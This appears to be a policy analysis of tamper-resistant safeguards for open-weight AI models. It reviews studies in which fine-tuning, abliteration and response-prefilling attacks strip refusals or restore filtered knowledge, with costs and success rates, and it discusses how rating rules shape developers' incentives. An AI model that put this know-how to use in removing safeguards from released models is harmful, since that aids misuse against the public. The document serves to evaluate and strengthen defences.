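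Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, published in February 2026, to make such tests more consistent. It subjects each model to nine kinds of tampering and tries 40 combinations of settings for each kind, or about 360 attempts per model. Five of the 21 models tested were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR and circuit breaking. Despite these defences, each scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after its most damaging attack, as did the other models. That attack was usually fine-tuning that taught the model to obey jailbreaks. However, TamperBench measures whether models refuse harmful requests, while TAR's main claim was about restricting knowledge, so this result applies to the weaker of TAR's two uses.

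*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested attacks that need no fine-tuning against two defences, TAR and SEAM. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. The attacks were abliteration and a method that starts the model's answer for it. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the success rate from 2% to 73% against SEAM and from 5% to 26% against TAR. On an undefended model, the rate rose from 13% to 85%.

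TAR clearly held up better here than SEAM. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting figures for TAR on its two other sets of requests (62% and 68% on one, 33% and 77% on the other), but TAR's attack success rate is lower than SEAM's whichever figure is right. The counting also favors the attacker, who got up to 96 tries at each request. Kuo and colleagues then trained models to resist abliteration as well, which lowered the success rates by 10 to 20% but didn't stop the attacks.

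In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack for longer. They applied six defences to each of four open-weight models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, with three passes through the examples at each of three training speeds. The model became more harmful in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest speed, the defended models' final harmfulness scores were within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

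One exception was a defence called VAA, which trains the model to keep refusing when its weights shift slightly. It kept harmfulness low on one model, Zephyr-7B, at every measurement. In some other runs, the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, which would make it less useful to an attacker.

Zloczower and colleagues offer an explanation for why defences wear off. They surveyed 15 defences and found that each protects only against a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights slightly or trains for a fixed number of steps, as in TAR's 64-step inner loop. The developer must set that limit before release, and the attacker can then exceed it by training for longer.

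| Safeguard | What its developers reported | What others found |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Over 90% refusals after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples | Qi and colleagues: can fail when the examples are shuffled |
| TAR, for dangerous knowledge | Biology score of 35% on average after attacks, against 70.5% with no defence | Qi and colleagues: can fail with a different random order |
| TAR, for refusals | Jailbreaks succeed 64% of the time after fine-tuning, against 73% | Kuo and colleagues: 26% success on BeaverTails without fine-tuning |
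| SEAM | Harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general ability | Kuo and colleagues: 73% success on BeaverTails without fine-tuning |
| VAA | Refusals survive small changes to the weights | Zloczower and colleagues: held on one model of four |
| Filtered training data | Substantial resistance over 10,000 steps | Under $100 of computing to undo, given suitable data |

Among the defences built by extra training, TAR and VAA seem to have held up best, but these tests don't show which is better because Kuo and colleagues didn't test VAA and Zloczower and colleagues didn't test TAR. Filtering has withstood fine-tuning for longer than either. The estimate in the last row of the table comes from a study of how well filtering lasts in a different kind of model.

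### A cheaper test of filtering

A protein language model learns from chains of amino acids much as an ordinary language model learns from sentences. It can help predict, for example, which mutations will leave a protein working. Biologists usually release these models with open weights, and someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous pathogen. The standard safeguard has become filtering data on viruses out of the pretraining data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well this works.

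They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out these proteins mainly affected predictions about viral proteins. As the unfiltered models grew from the smallest size to the largest, their predictions about mutations improved on both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models made 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins also widened with size, so the filter had a larger effect on the more capable models.

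The safeguard worked better on some viruses than on others, which a developer looking only at the average would miss. In the largest model, most of the effect on mutation predictions came from the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly got worse.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out of the training data. Even the largest model regained its ability to predict viral sequences after 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 processor, which cost $47 to $79. Training that model from scratch would cost roughly $19,000 at the same prices, using the common rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token. An attacker who starts from the released model saves more than 99% of that cost, despite the filtering.

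Larger models cost more to restore, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest the cost could become an obstacle for much larger ones. If the cost grew in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger would cost about $8,000. That might deter a hobbyist, but probably not a funded group.

They also estimate, from the reported running times, that one full attack to undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance* takes about ten hours on a single high-end processor and costs roughly $50. O'Brien and colleagues had presented 10,000 steps as a measure of resistance, but that number is much less impressive given the low cost. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model.

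The data is easy to get for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, a similar study of DNA models, also found that fine-tuning could quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases. Filtering seems to work for about as long as the missing data stays hard to find. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data as well as filtering it. Their results give some support to this, because the models mostly needed data from a viral family to perform well on it and couldn't easily generalize from other families.

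None of these tests measured harm directly. Predicting viral mutations well is far from enough to make a weapon, and no accepted test measures how much a model's skill at it raises the risk of one being made.

### Why halving the biology made no difference

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to be evidence against filtering training data. Wallace and colleagues found that the model matched o4-mini in biology after training on only about half as much biology data. If halving the data had no visible effect, it may be hard to see how filtering achieves anything.

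One likely reason is that a filter has to catch nearly everything. Suppose a fact appears in ten training documents and a filter removes each with probability *q*. The chance that it removes all ten is *q*¹⁰, which is about 0.1% when *q* is 0.5 and about 90% when *q* is 0.99. Removing half the documents on a subject would therefore leave almost every such fact in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed every document that contained two suspect words, even harmless ones, and Maiwald and colleagues removed whole families of proteins.

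In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This cut the model's above-chance score on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, but left most of the capability that the test measures. For example, on a test where guessing gets 25%, a model that would have scored 55% would score about 45%.

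The gpt-oss comparison is also weaker evidence than the other experiments. O'Brien and colleagues trained the same model on different data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models that could differ in many ways besides their biology data. Several of OpenAI's tests were also about fixing ordinary laboratory procedures, and a filter aimed at hazardous material would leave most text about those procedures in the training data. The comparison shows that a developer can't assume a filter has worked because it removed a lot of text, but it provides little evidence about what a stricter filter would have done.

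### Biology and hacking

Filtering training data works best when a dangerous ability depends on specific facts that appear in a limited number of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why it worked for biology when other groups had less success filtering out toxic text. A model doesn't need rare information to be rude or go along with a harmful request. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxicity, the filtering did not consistently protect against fine-tuning.

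Much of the knowledge about what makes a pathogen dangerous is factual in this sense. A model can't easily deduce how a particular virus behaves from general principles, because people learned it through experiments and recorded it in specialist papers. A developer can remove many of those papers from the training data and still have a model that explains how cells work.

Hacking relies much more on general skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read code, work out what it does and notice where it goes wrong, and it needs the same skills to help a programmer fix bugs. A developer could filter guides to breaking into systems from the training data, but a model that had read enough ordinary code might rediscover the methods. Preventing that would require removing so much programming material that few customers would want the model. The gpt-oss tests are consistent with this, since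 the model's hacking was limited mostly by its poor handling of long tasks.

Hacking is also easier to practise than biology. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a test system has worked, so a model can learn by trial and error without any documents about the method. Checking a laboratory procedure requires running the experiment.

TAR's cybersecurity results are not a clear counterexample, even though the protected model's score stayed near chance, because the test used multiple-choice questions about facts. A model can fail those and still be good at finding flaws in code. The contrast between the two fields is an inference and not yet an experimental result, since neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Maiwald and colleagues tried filtering out hacking material.

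The advantage in biology also has a drawback, because vaccine researchers need to know about dangerous viruses too. *Deep Ignorance* left virology out of its harmless-biology tests because the subject overlapped too much with the material the filter targeted, so its finding that general ability survived doesn't show how useful the model would be to a virologist.

### What a durability claim has to state

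Qi and colleagues compare evaluating a tamper-resistant safeguard to rating a safe. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know what protection they are getting, and nobody takes the rating to mean that the safe can't be opened. A developer that wants credit for a tamper-resistant safeguard should be able to say just as specifically what it can withstand.

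A claim that a safeguard survives fine-tuning should first state the attack budget, including the amount and type of data, the computing power and its price, and the skill the attacker would need. The number of training steps isn't enough, because steps vary in size and cost very little. Testers should also report whether they stopped because the attack had stalled or because they had reached their limit. Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting harmfulness against training time, following a rule from older research on attacking AI systems that doubling the attacker's effort shouldn't make the attack more successful. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the test has shown only that the safeguard delays the attacker.

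Testers should repeat each attack with different random orders and a range of settings, and report the worst result alongside the average. They should include attacks without fine-tuning, which a real attacker is likely to try first, and combinations such as fine-tuning a model and then giving it the missing documents. If an attack defeats a safeguard, the claim about that safeguard should name the attack as an exception.

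The claim should also include how much capability ordinary users lose when the developer adds the safeguard, and how much the attacker loses when it is removed. The loss to ordinary users can be large, as TAR's double-digit losses in biology and chemistry show. The loss to the attacker can change how effective a defence appears. When Hossain and colleagues let attacked models lose up to 20% of their general-knowledge score instead of 10%, the attacks looked even more harmful. With no limit, some of the most compliant models were probably too damaged to be much help to anyone.

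Finally, somebody other than the developer should run the test. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers on tamper resistance often report that a defence survives thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed at most several hundred. This gap can arise without dishonesty, because developers know which attacks they trained against and it is hard to think of the ones they missed.

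Even the best-supported claim does not fully meet these standards. O'Brien and colleagues stated their budget, tried several kinds of attack, reported the combination that beat every defence, and released their models for others to test. But the outside estimate of what it takes to undo their filter was calculated from the O'Brien team's own running times, and both teams included staff from the UK AI Security Institute.

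## What each way of rating rewards developers for building

Refusal training takes little effort, and most developers already know how to do it. A safeguard that survives fine-tuning takes more research and can make the model less useful, as when TAR reduced general knowledge. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to pick the easiest safeguard that earns an acceptable rating, so the rating method affects which safeguards companies build.

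### A worked example

Suppose a company may release a model's weights only if its danger score is 60 or below. Without safeguards, the model scores 80. The company can add refusal training at a cost of 1, or a tamper-resistant safeguard at a cost of 5. Either one lowers the released version's score to 10. When testers fine-tune each version with a fixed attack budget, the version with refusal training loses its refusals and returns to 80, but the tamper-resistant version rises only to 45. The numbers are illustrative.

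| What the company has to rate | Score with refusal training (cost 1) | Score with the tamper-resistant safeguard (cost 5) | Cheapest way to earn release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The released version | 10 | 10 | Refusal training |
| The model with all safeguards off | 80 | 80 | Neither works |
| The model after a fixed attack budget | 80 | 45 | The tamper-resistant safeguard |

If the company rates the released version, tamper resistance costs it an extra 4 and doesn't improve the rating. If it rates the model with all safeguards off, neither safeguard gets the model released, so it has no reason to pay for either. The tamper-resistant safeguard is worth buying only if the company rates the model under a fixed attack budget and release is worth more than 5 to it.

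Companies have reasons to build safeguards under any rating rule. Mark Zuckerberg argued in September that the legal and financial consequences of causing harm push companies to be careful, and that users will reject models that don't act as they intend, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But these pressures mostly favour safeguards that customers notice. Thinking Machines Lab reported that Inkling scored 78.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a safety test, while five open-weight rivals scored between 36.0% and 77.6%. A business choosing a chatbot can use that comparison. It has much less reason to care whether the refusals would survive fine-tuning by a stranger, because the people harmed would usually be others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that private incentives to develop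 robust safeguards for open-weight models are limited. A rating rule could strengthen those incentives.

### How the attack budget changes the result

The fixed attack budget works in the example because it is large enough to defeat refusal training but too small to defeat the other safeguard. The advantage disappears with a budget outside that range.

| Attack budget | Score with refusal training | Score with the tamper-resistant safeguard | What earns release |
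|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 10 | 10 | Either safeguard |
| $100 of fine-tuning | 80 | 45 | Only the tamper-resistant safeguard |
| $10,000 of fine-tuning | 80 | 70 | Neither |

The budget that testers assume an attacker has affects whether developers have reason to build tamper-resistant safeguards. OpenAI assumed that someone attacking gpt-oss might spend millions of dollars, while researchers have undone data filtering in protein models for less than $100. If every developer had to test at OpenAI's budget, today's tamper-resistant safeguards would probably fail, and developers would have little more reason to build them than if testers switched every safeguard off.

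Lowering the budget until current safeguards pass would restore the reward, but companies would earn it for stopping attackers who can't afford a few hours of computing. The budget should depend on who might attack the model. If no existing safeguard can withstand a realistic attack, a rule that blocks release is working correctly, even though it gives companies no immediate reason to adopt the existing ones. The rule could still encourage a company to invest in a better safeguard if the company believes it can succeed. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier to misuse.

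### Passing the test without a better safeguard

An attack budget limits what testers may spend but doesn't ensure that they use the budget well. Suppose the company in the example uses refusal training and then attacks its own model with poorly chosen settings, and the score rises only to 55. The company can then release the model at a cost of 1, and the weak attack has saved it the 4 it would otherwise have spent on a better safeguard.

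This can happen without any dishonesty. Staff who get a score of 55 have little reason to keep attacking, whereas staff who get 65 will want to check for mistakes. They also have a lot of discretion, because a fine-tuning attack can vary in its examples, training speed, number of steps and training method, and researchers don't yet know which combinations a good test has to include. An attacker can also merge the model with another, prune parts of it or compress it. Casper and colleagues warn that, without common tests for tampering, developers may use superficial safeguards to game their evaluations.

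Publishing a standard attack would solve that problem but create another, because a company could train its model to resist that particular attack. The model might then score 45 after the standard attack and 80 after a slightly different one. A defence can also be very narrow by accident. The defences RepNoise and TAR could fail when other researchers changed only the random order of the training examples.

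If a company may release untested models but not models that have failed a test, its cheapest approach is not to test. Suppose a release is worth 20 to the company, a test costs 1, and there is a 30% chance that the test finds a score above 60, which counts as a failure. If the company can't fix a failure, testing costs it 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 on average. If a safeguard costing 5 would fix the problem, the average cost falls to 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5. A strict limit therefore discourages voluntary testing most when good safeguards don't exist. A rule that also barred untested models would remove the advantage of not testing.

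### Safeguards that remove knowledge

Data filtering is an exception to the result that no safeguard pays when testers switch everything off, because a helpful-only model still lacks what the filter removed. If a filter cut the danger score in the example by a third, as Chen and colleagues cut their model's above-chance score on harmful capabilities, the model would score about 53 with its refusals off, and the company could release it. (A fall in test accuracy doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in danger.)

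A pre-mitigation rating therefore rewards filtering without anyone having to choose an attack budget, but the reward can be too generous. If an attacker can find the missing documents and train the model on them, the score might rise from 53 to 70, and a helpful-only test would not detect that increase. A company would get as much credit for leaving out material that anyone can download as for leaving out material that is hard to find.

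Filtering training data is also a riskier investment than refusal training. The filter itself can take little compute, but the company may not discover that it has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again, whereas it can repair weak refusals in days. A rule that rates models on a fine-tuned copy therefore has to be in place before training starts if it is to encourage filtering. A company that learns of the rule just before release can still add some defences to the finished model, but it is too late to filter the training data.

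### Hosting the model instead

A company whose model fails the test for open weights can still offer it as a hosted service. Suppose open release is worth *V* to the company and hosting is worth *H*, and that refusal training is enough for a hosted release. The company will build the tamper-resistant safeguard only if

*V* − 5 > *H* − 1

The value of open release has to exceed the value of hosting by more than 4. For a company that earns most of its money by selling access, open release may be worth less than hosting, and a strict test will lead the company to keep the weights private.

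That may be a good result for safety, since a host can monitor users and withdraw the model. But it doesn't improve the safeguards on open-weight models that other companies release, and it suits some businesses better than others. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies selling closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition.

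Supporters of open weights also object to treating hosting as the safe choice. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes the July industry letter, which 235 companies had signed by then, as warning that closed models can be breached, be misused or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. This is a reason to test hosted models against jailbreaks and theft as seriously as open ones against fine-tuning. Open models still need the fine-tuning test, because a hosted model's weaknesses don't make an altered open-weight model any less dangerous.

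### How rivals' releases weaken the reward

A company can also justify a release by comparing its model with those that people can already download. Suppose the rule allows any model that scores, after an attack, at most 5 points above the most dangerous open-weight model available. If that model scores 58, the next can score 63, and later ones 68, 73 and 78. After those four releases, the company in the example can publish its model with a score of 80 and no lasting safeguard. Paying 5 for tamper resistance at the start would only have let it release the model earlier. A company that expects a rival to release something similar soon may therefore find it cheaper to wait.

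The baseline can rise but not fall, because it is set by the most dangerous model available, and nobody can withdraw that model. One careless company can therefore relax the rule for everyone, and it stays relaxed even if a careful company releases a model scoring 45.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes how Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. It may have raised the baseline for danger in some fields but not others, since it did poorly at building software attacks. A rival's release can also make the next model easier to build. Thinking Machines Lab used data generated by existing open models, including the earlier Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The lab then justified releasing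 Inkling largely by comparing it with open models.

Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI gave this kind of comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could not meaningfully intervene after releasing the weights. This is understandable, but the comparison therefore counted most in a case where a mistake would permanently raise the baseline.

There is still a good argument for considering rivals, because blocking a careful company's release can leave users with an equally dangerous model from a careless one. Thinking Machines Lab took a middle position, writing that finding no advance in dangerous capability was "important but not sufficient".

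A developer could keep an absolute limit alongside the comparison, so that a model scoring above 60 would fail whatever its rivals had done. It could also compare every model with what people could do in a fixed year, as OpenAI does with its 2021 baseline for biology. Either approach would still reward tamper resistance, but would sometimes block a release that would have added very little risk.

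### What developers say they have done

Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of the most downloaded model from each of ten organisations that released popular open-weight models in 2025. Six of the ten organisations mentioned choosing or filtering data for safety. Two of these, Alibaba (for Qwen3) and Google (for Gemma 3), gave it no more than three sentences, and some of the six were describing data for later safety training rather than filtering of the original training text. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training or a staged release, and only OpenAI reported attacking its model by fine-tuning it.

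Based on the example, we would expect this pattern if developers mostly rated released versions, but it doesn't show that the rating method was the cause. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may not be using these methods, may be using them without reporting it, or may be waiting for methods that work. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported investigating data filters, but that the details and effectiveness of their methods aren't public. Customers and regulators can't reward developers for an effective filter if they don't know how well it works.

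OpenAI has documented a link between a rating and a release. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the fine-tuning results "contributed to our decision" to publish gpt-oss. The link between the rating and OpenAI's safeguards is weaker. The company reused a weapons filter it had built for GPT-4o, a hosted model, so it can't have originally built the filter in anticipation of a fine-tuning test. OpenAI also halved some of the biology data, which it hadn't done for o4-mini. This suggests that it took extra care because it planned to release the weights, but this is an inference. In any case, the fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold, so OpenAI didn't need a tamper-resistant safeguard to justify the release.

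Thinking Machines Lab said little about what it filtered out of Inkling's training data. Its model card mentions removing data to improve quality or "to advance safety or other objectives", but doesn't name any subject. The company also advises customers to add their own filters rather than rely on the model's refusals alone. That is sensible advice for a business running a chatbot, but an attacker won't add filters.

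The company did stage one release. When it published Inkling's weights on 15 July, it offered only a preview of the lighter Inkling-Small and promised that model's weights after testing. By 31 July, it was describing both models as released. Because the larger model's weights were already public, the delay probably had little to do with containing a dangerous capability. Z.AI's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights is a clearer example of a delay for safety, since the reported reason was the risk of cyberattacks.

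Meta's Muse Spark is the best evidence that a rating can affect how a company releases a model. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that the model had probably reached "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta then added several layers of protection, reported excellent refusal results, and released the model as a hosted service in April 2026. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI* reports that Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave safety as a reason for keeping the weights closed. He said the model had triggered high-risk findings early in training, especially in biology, and argued that hosting let Meta apply safeguards that open weights would not have.

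Safety was the documented motive, but it may not have been the only one. Thomas Randall, an analyst quoted by Mint, said that Meta needed a reliable proprietary model. Meta had just spent $14.3 billion on a deal with Wang's former company, Scale AI, and might have wanted to keep the resulting model to itself even if the biology tests had gone well.

Meta's motives became less clear over the following months. In August, Zuckerberg called for American open models to be the best in the world (Fortune, 2026), which is a competitive reason for releasing weights. In September, Meta wouldn't say whether it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). On 15 October, Meta published an open-weight version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters. It kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed, according to *Meta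 expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

Meta says its framework applies the same standards to open and hosted models. If Muse Spark's biology capability made open release unacceptable in April, something had presumably changed by October. Meta might have altered the model, revised its estimate of the danger, or decided that rivals' releases had reduced the added risk. If rivals were the reason, this would be a real case of a rising baseline removing the need for a better safeguard. A score for the open version after a fine-tuning attack would help distinguish these explanations, but CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* doesn't include one.

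The cases are some evidence that ratings influence whether companies publish weights. No company in these cases said it had built a tamper-resistant safeguard to get a better rating.

### Ways to keep the incentive sound

A developer could publish the scores for the helpful-only model, the released version and the worst fine-tuned variant it could make. In the example, the company that used refusal training would report 80, 10 and 80, and the one that used tamper resistance would report 80, 10 and 45. Outsiders could then see the difference, which they would miss if both companies published only the 10.

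The main argument against this is that attackers can use high scores after fine-tuning to identify which models are worth altering. Wallace and colleagues faced a similar problem, so they described their methods in general terms and kept the altered weights private. A developer could likewise publish scores without the details of the fine-tuning. A harder problem is that scores from different companies' tests aren't comparable, so a company could look safer by choosing easier questions.

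Fixing the attack budget before testing starts would stop a company from choosing whichever budget its model can withstand. That budget would have to cover data and skill as well as money. To keep developers from training to the test, testers could announce the budget but keep the attacks secret, much as the UK AI Security Institute did with one attack on Che and colleagues' models. But secrecy makes it harder for other researchers to reproduce a result, or for a developer to challenge a faulty one.

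A fixed budget also goes out of date. If the cost of an attack halves every year, one that costs $10,000 at release will cost $2,500 two years later, and people will still have the weights. Developers could allow for this by reporting how much an attacker has to spend before the score passes 60. A rise from $300 to $9,000 would then count as progress, even if $9,000 weren't enough to justify release. Finding that amount takes many more test runs than checking whether a model passes at one fixed budget.

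Outside testers have less reason than the developer to stop at a convenient result. Zuckerberg supports a wide and varied network of them across the industry. But the developer often chooses the testers. If three groups would score the same altered model at 55, 65 and 70, a company can still pass if it can choose among them or publish only the result it likes. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a release needs outside tests.

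Outside testing can also be slow and expensive. The uncompressed Inkling needs at least 2 terabytes of processor memory to run, and few independent groups have that much. Casper and colleagues note that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test safeguards in good faith, and that some hinder them with legal or technical obstacles. Developers could remove those obstacles at little cost.

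Compulsory testing would cover companies that would rather not look for risks in their models. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He wants the tests to establish whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it. He accepts that testing would have to be global, including in China, to be effective. Critics can fairly reply that Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if open ones failed. Amodei's suggestion to test every sufficiently capable model and exempt less capable ones answers part of this objection, but much still depends on who sets the attack budget and the limit.

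All these proposals keep a single limit, so a company gains nothing by cutting its score from 80 to 61, and nothing more by cutting it from 60 to 30. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends tiers, with stricter conditions for more advanced models, and *Beyond the Binary* also favours tiers. With several levels of access, a company could gain something from a partial improvement, such as permission to let customers fine-tune a hosted model.

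Tiers give companies more boundaries to argue over, and some of the intermediate forms of access are impractical. A developer could split a model between the user's computer and its own server, so that nobody outside holds all of it. But the two parts have to communicate constantly, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small. A developer could also encrypt the model so that it runs only on approved inputs, but this currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the models in question.
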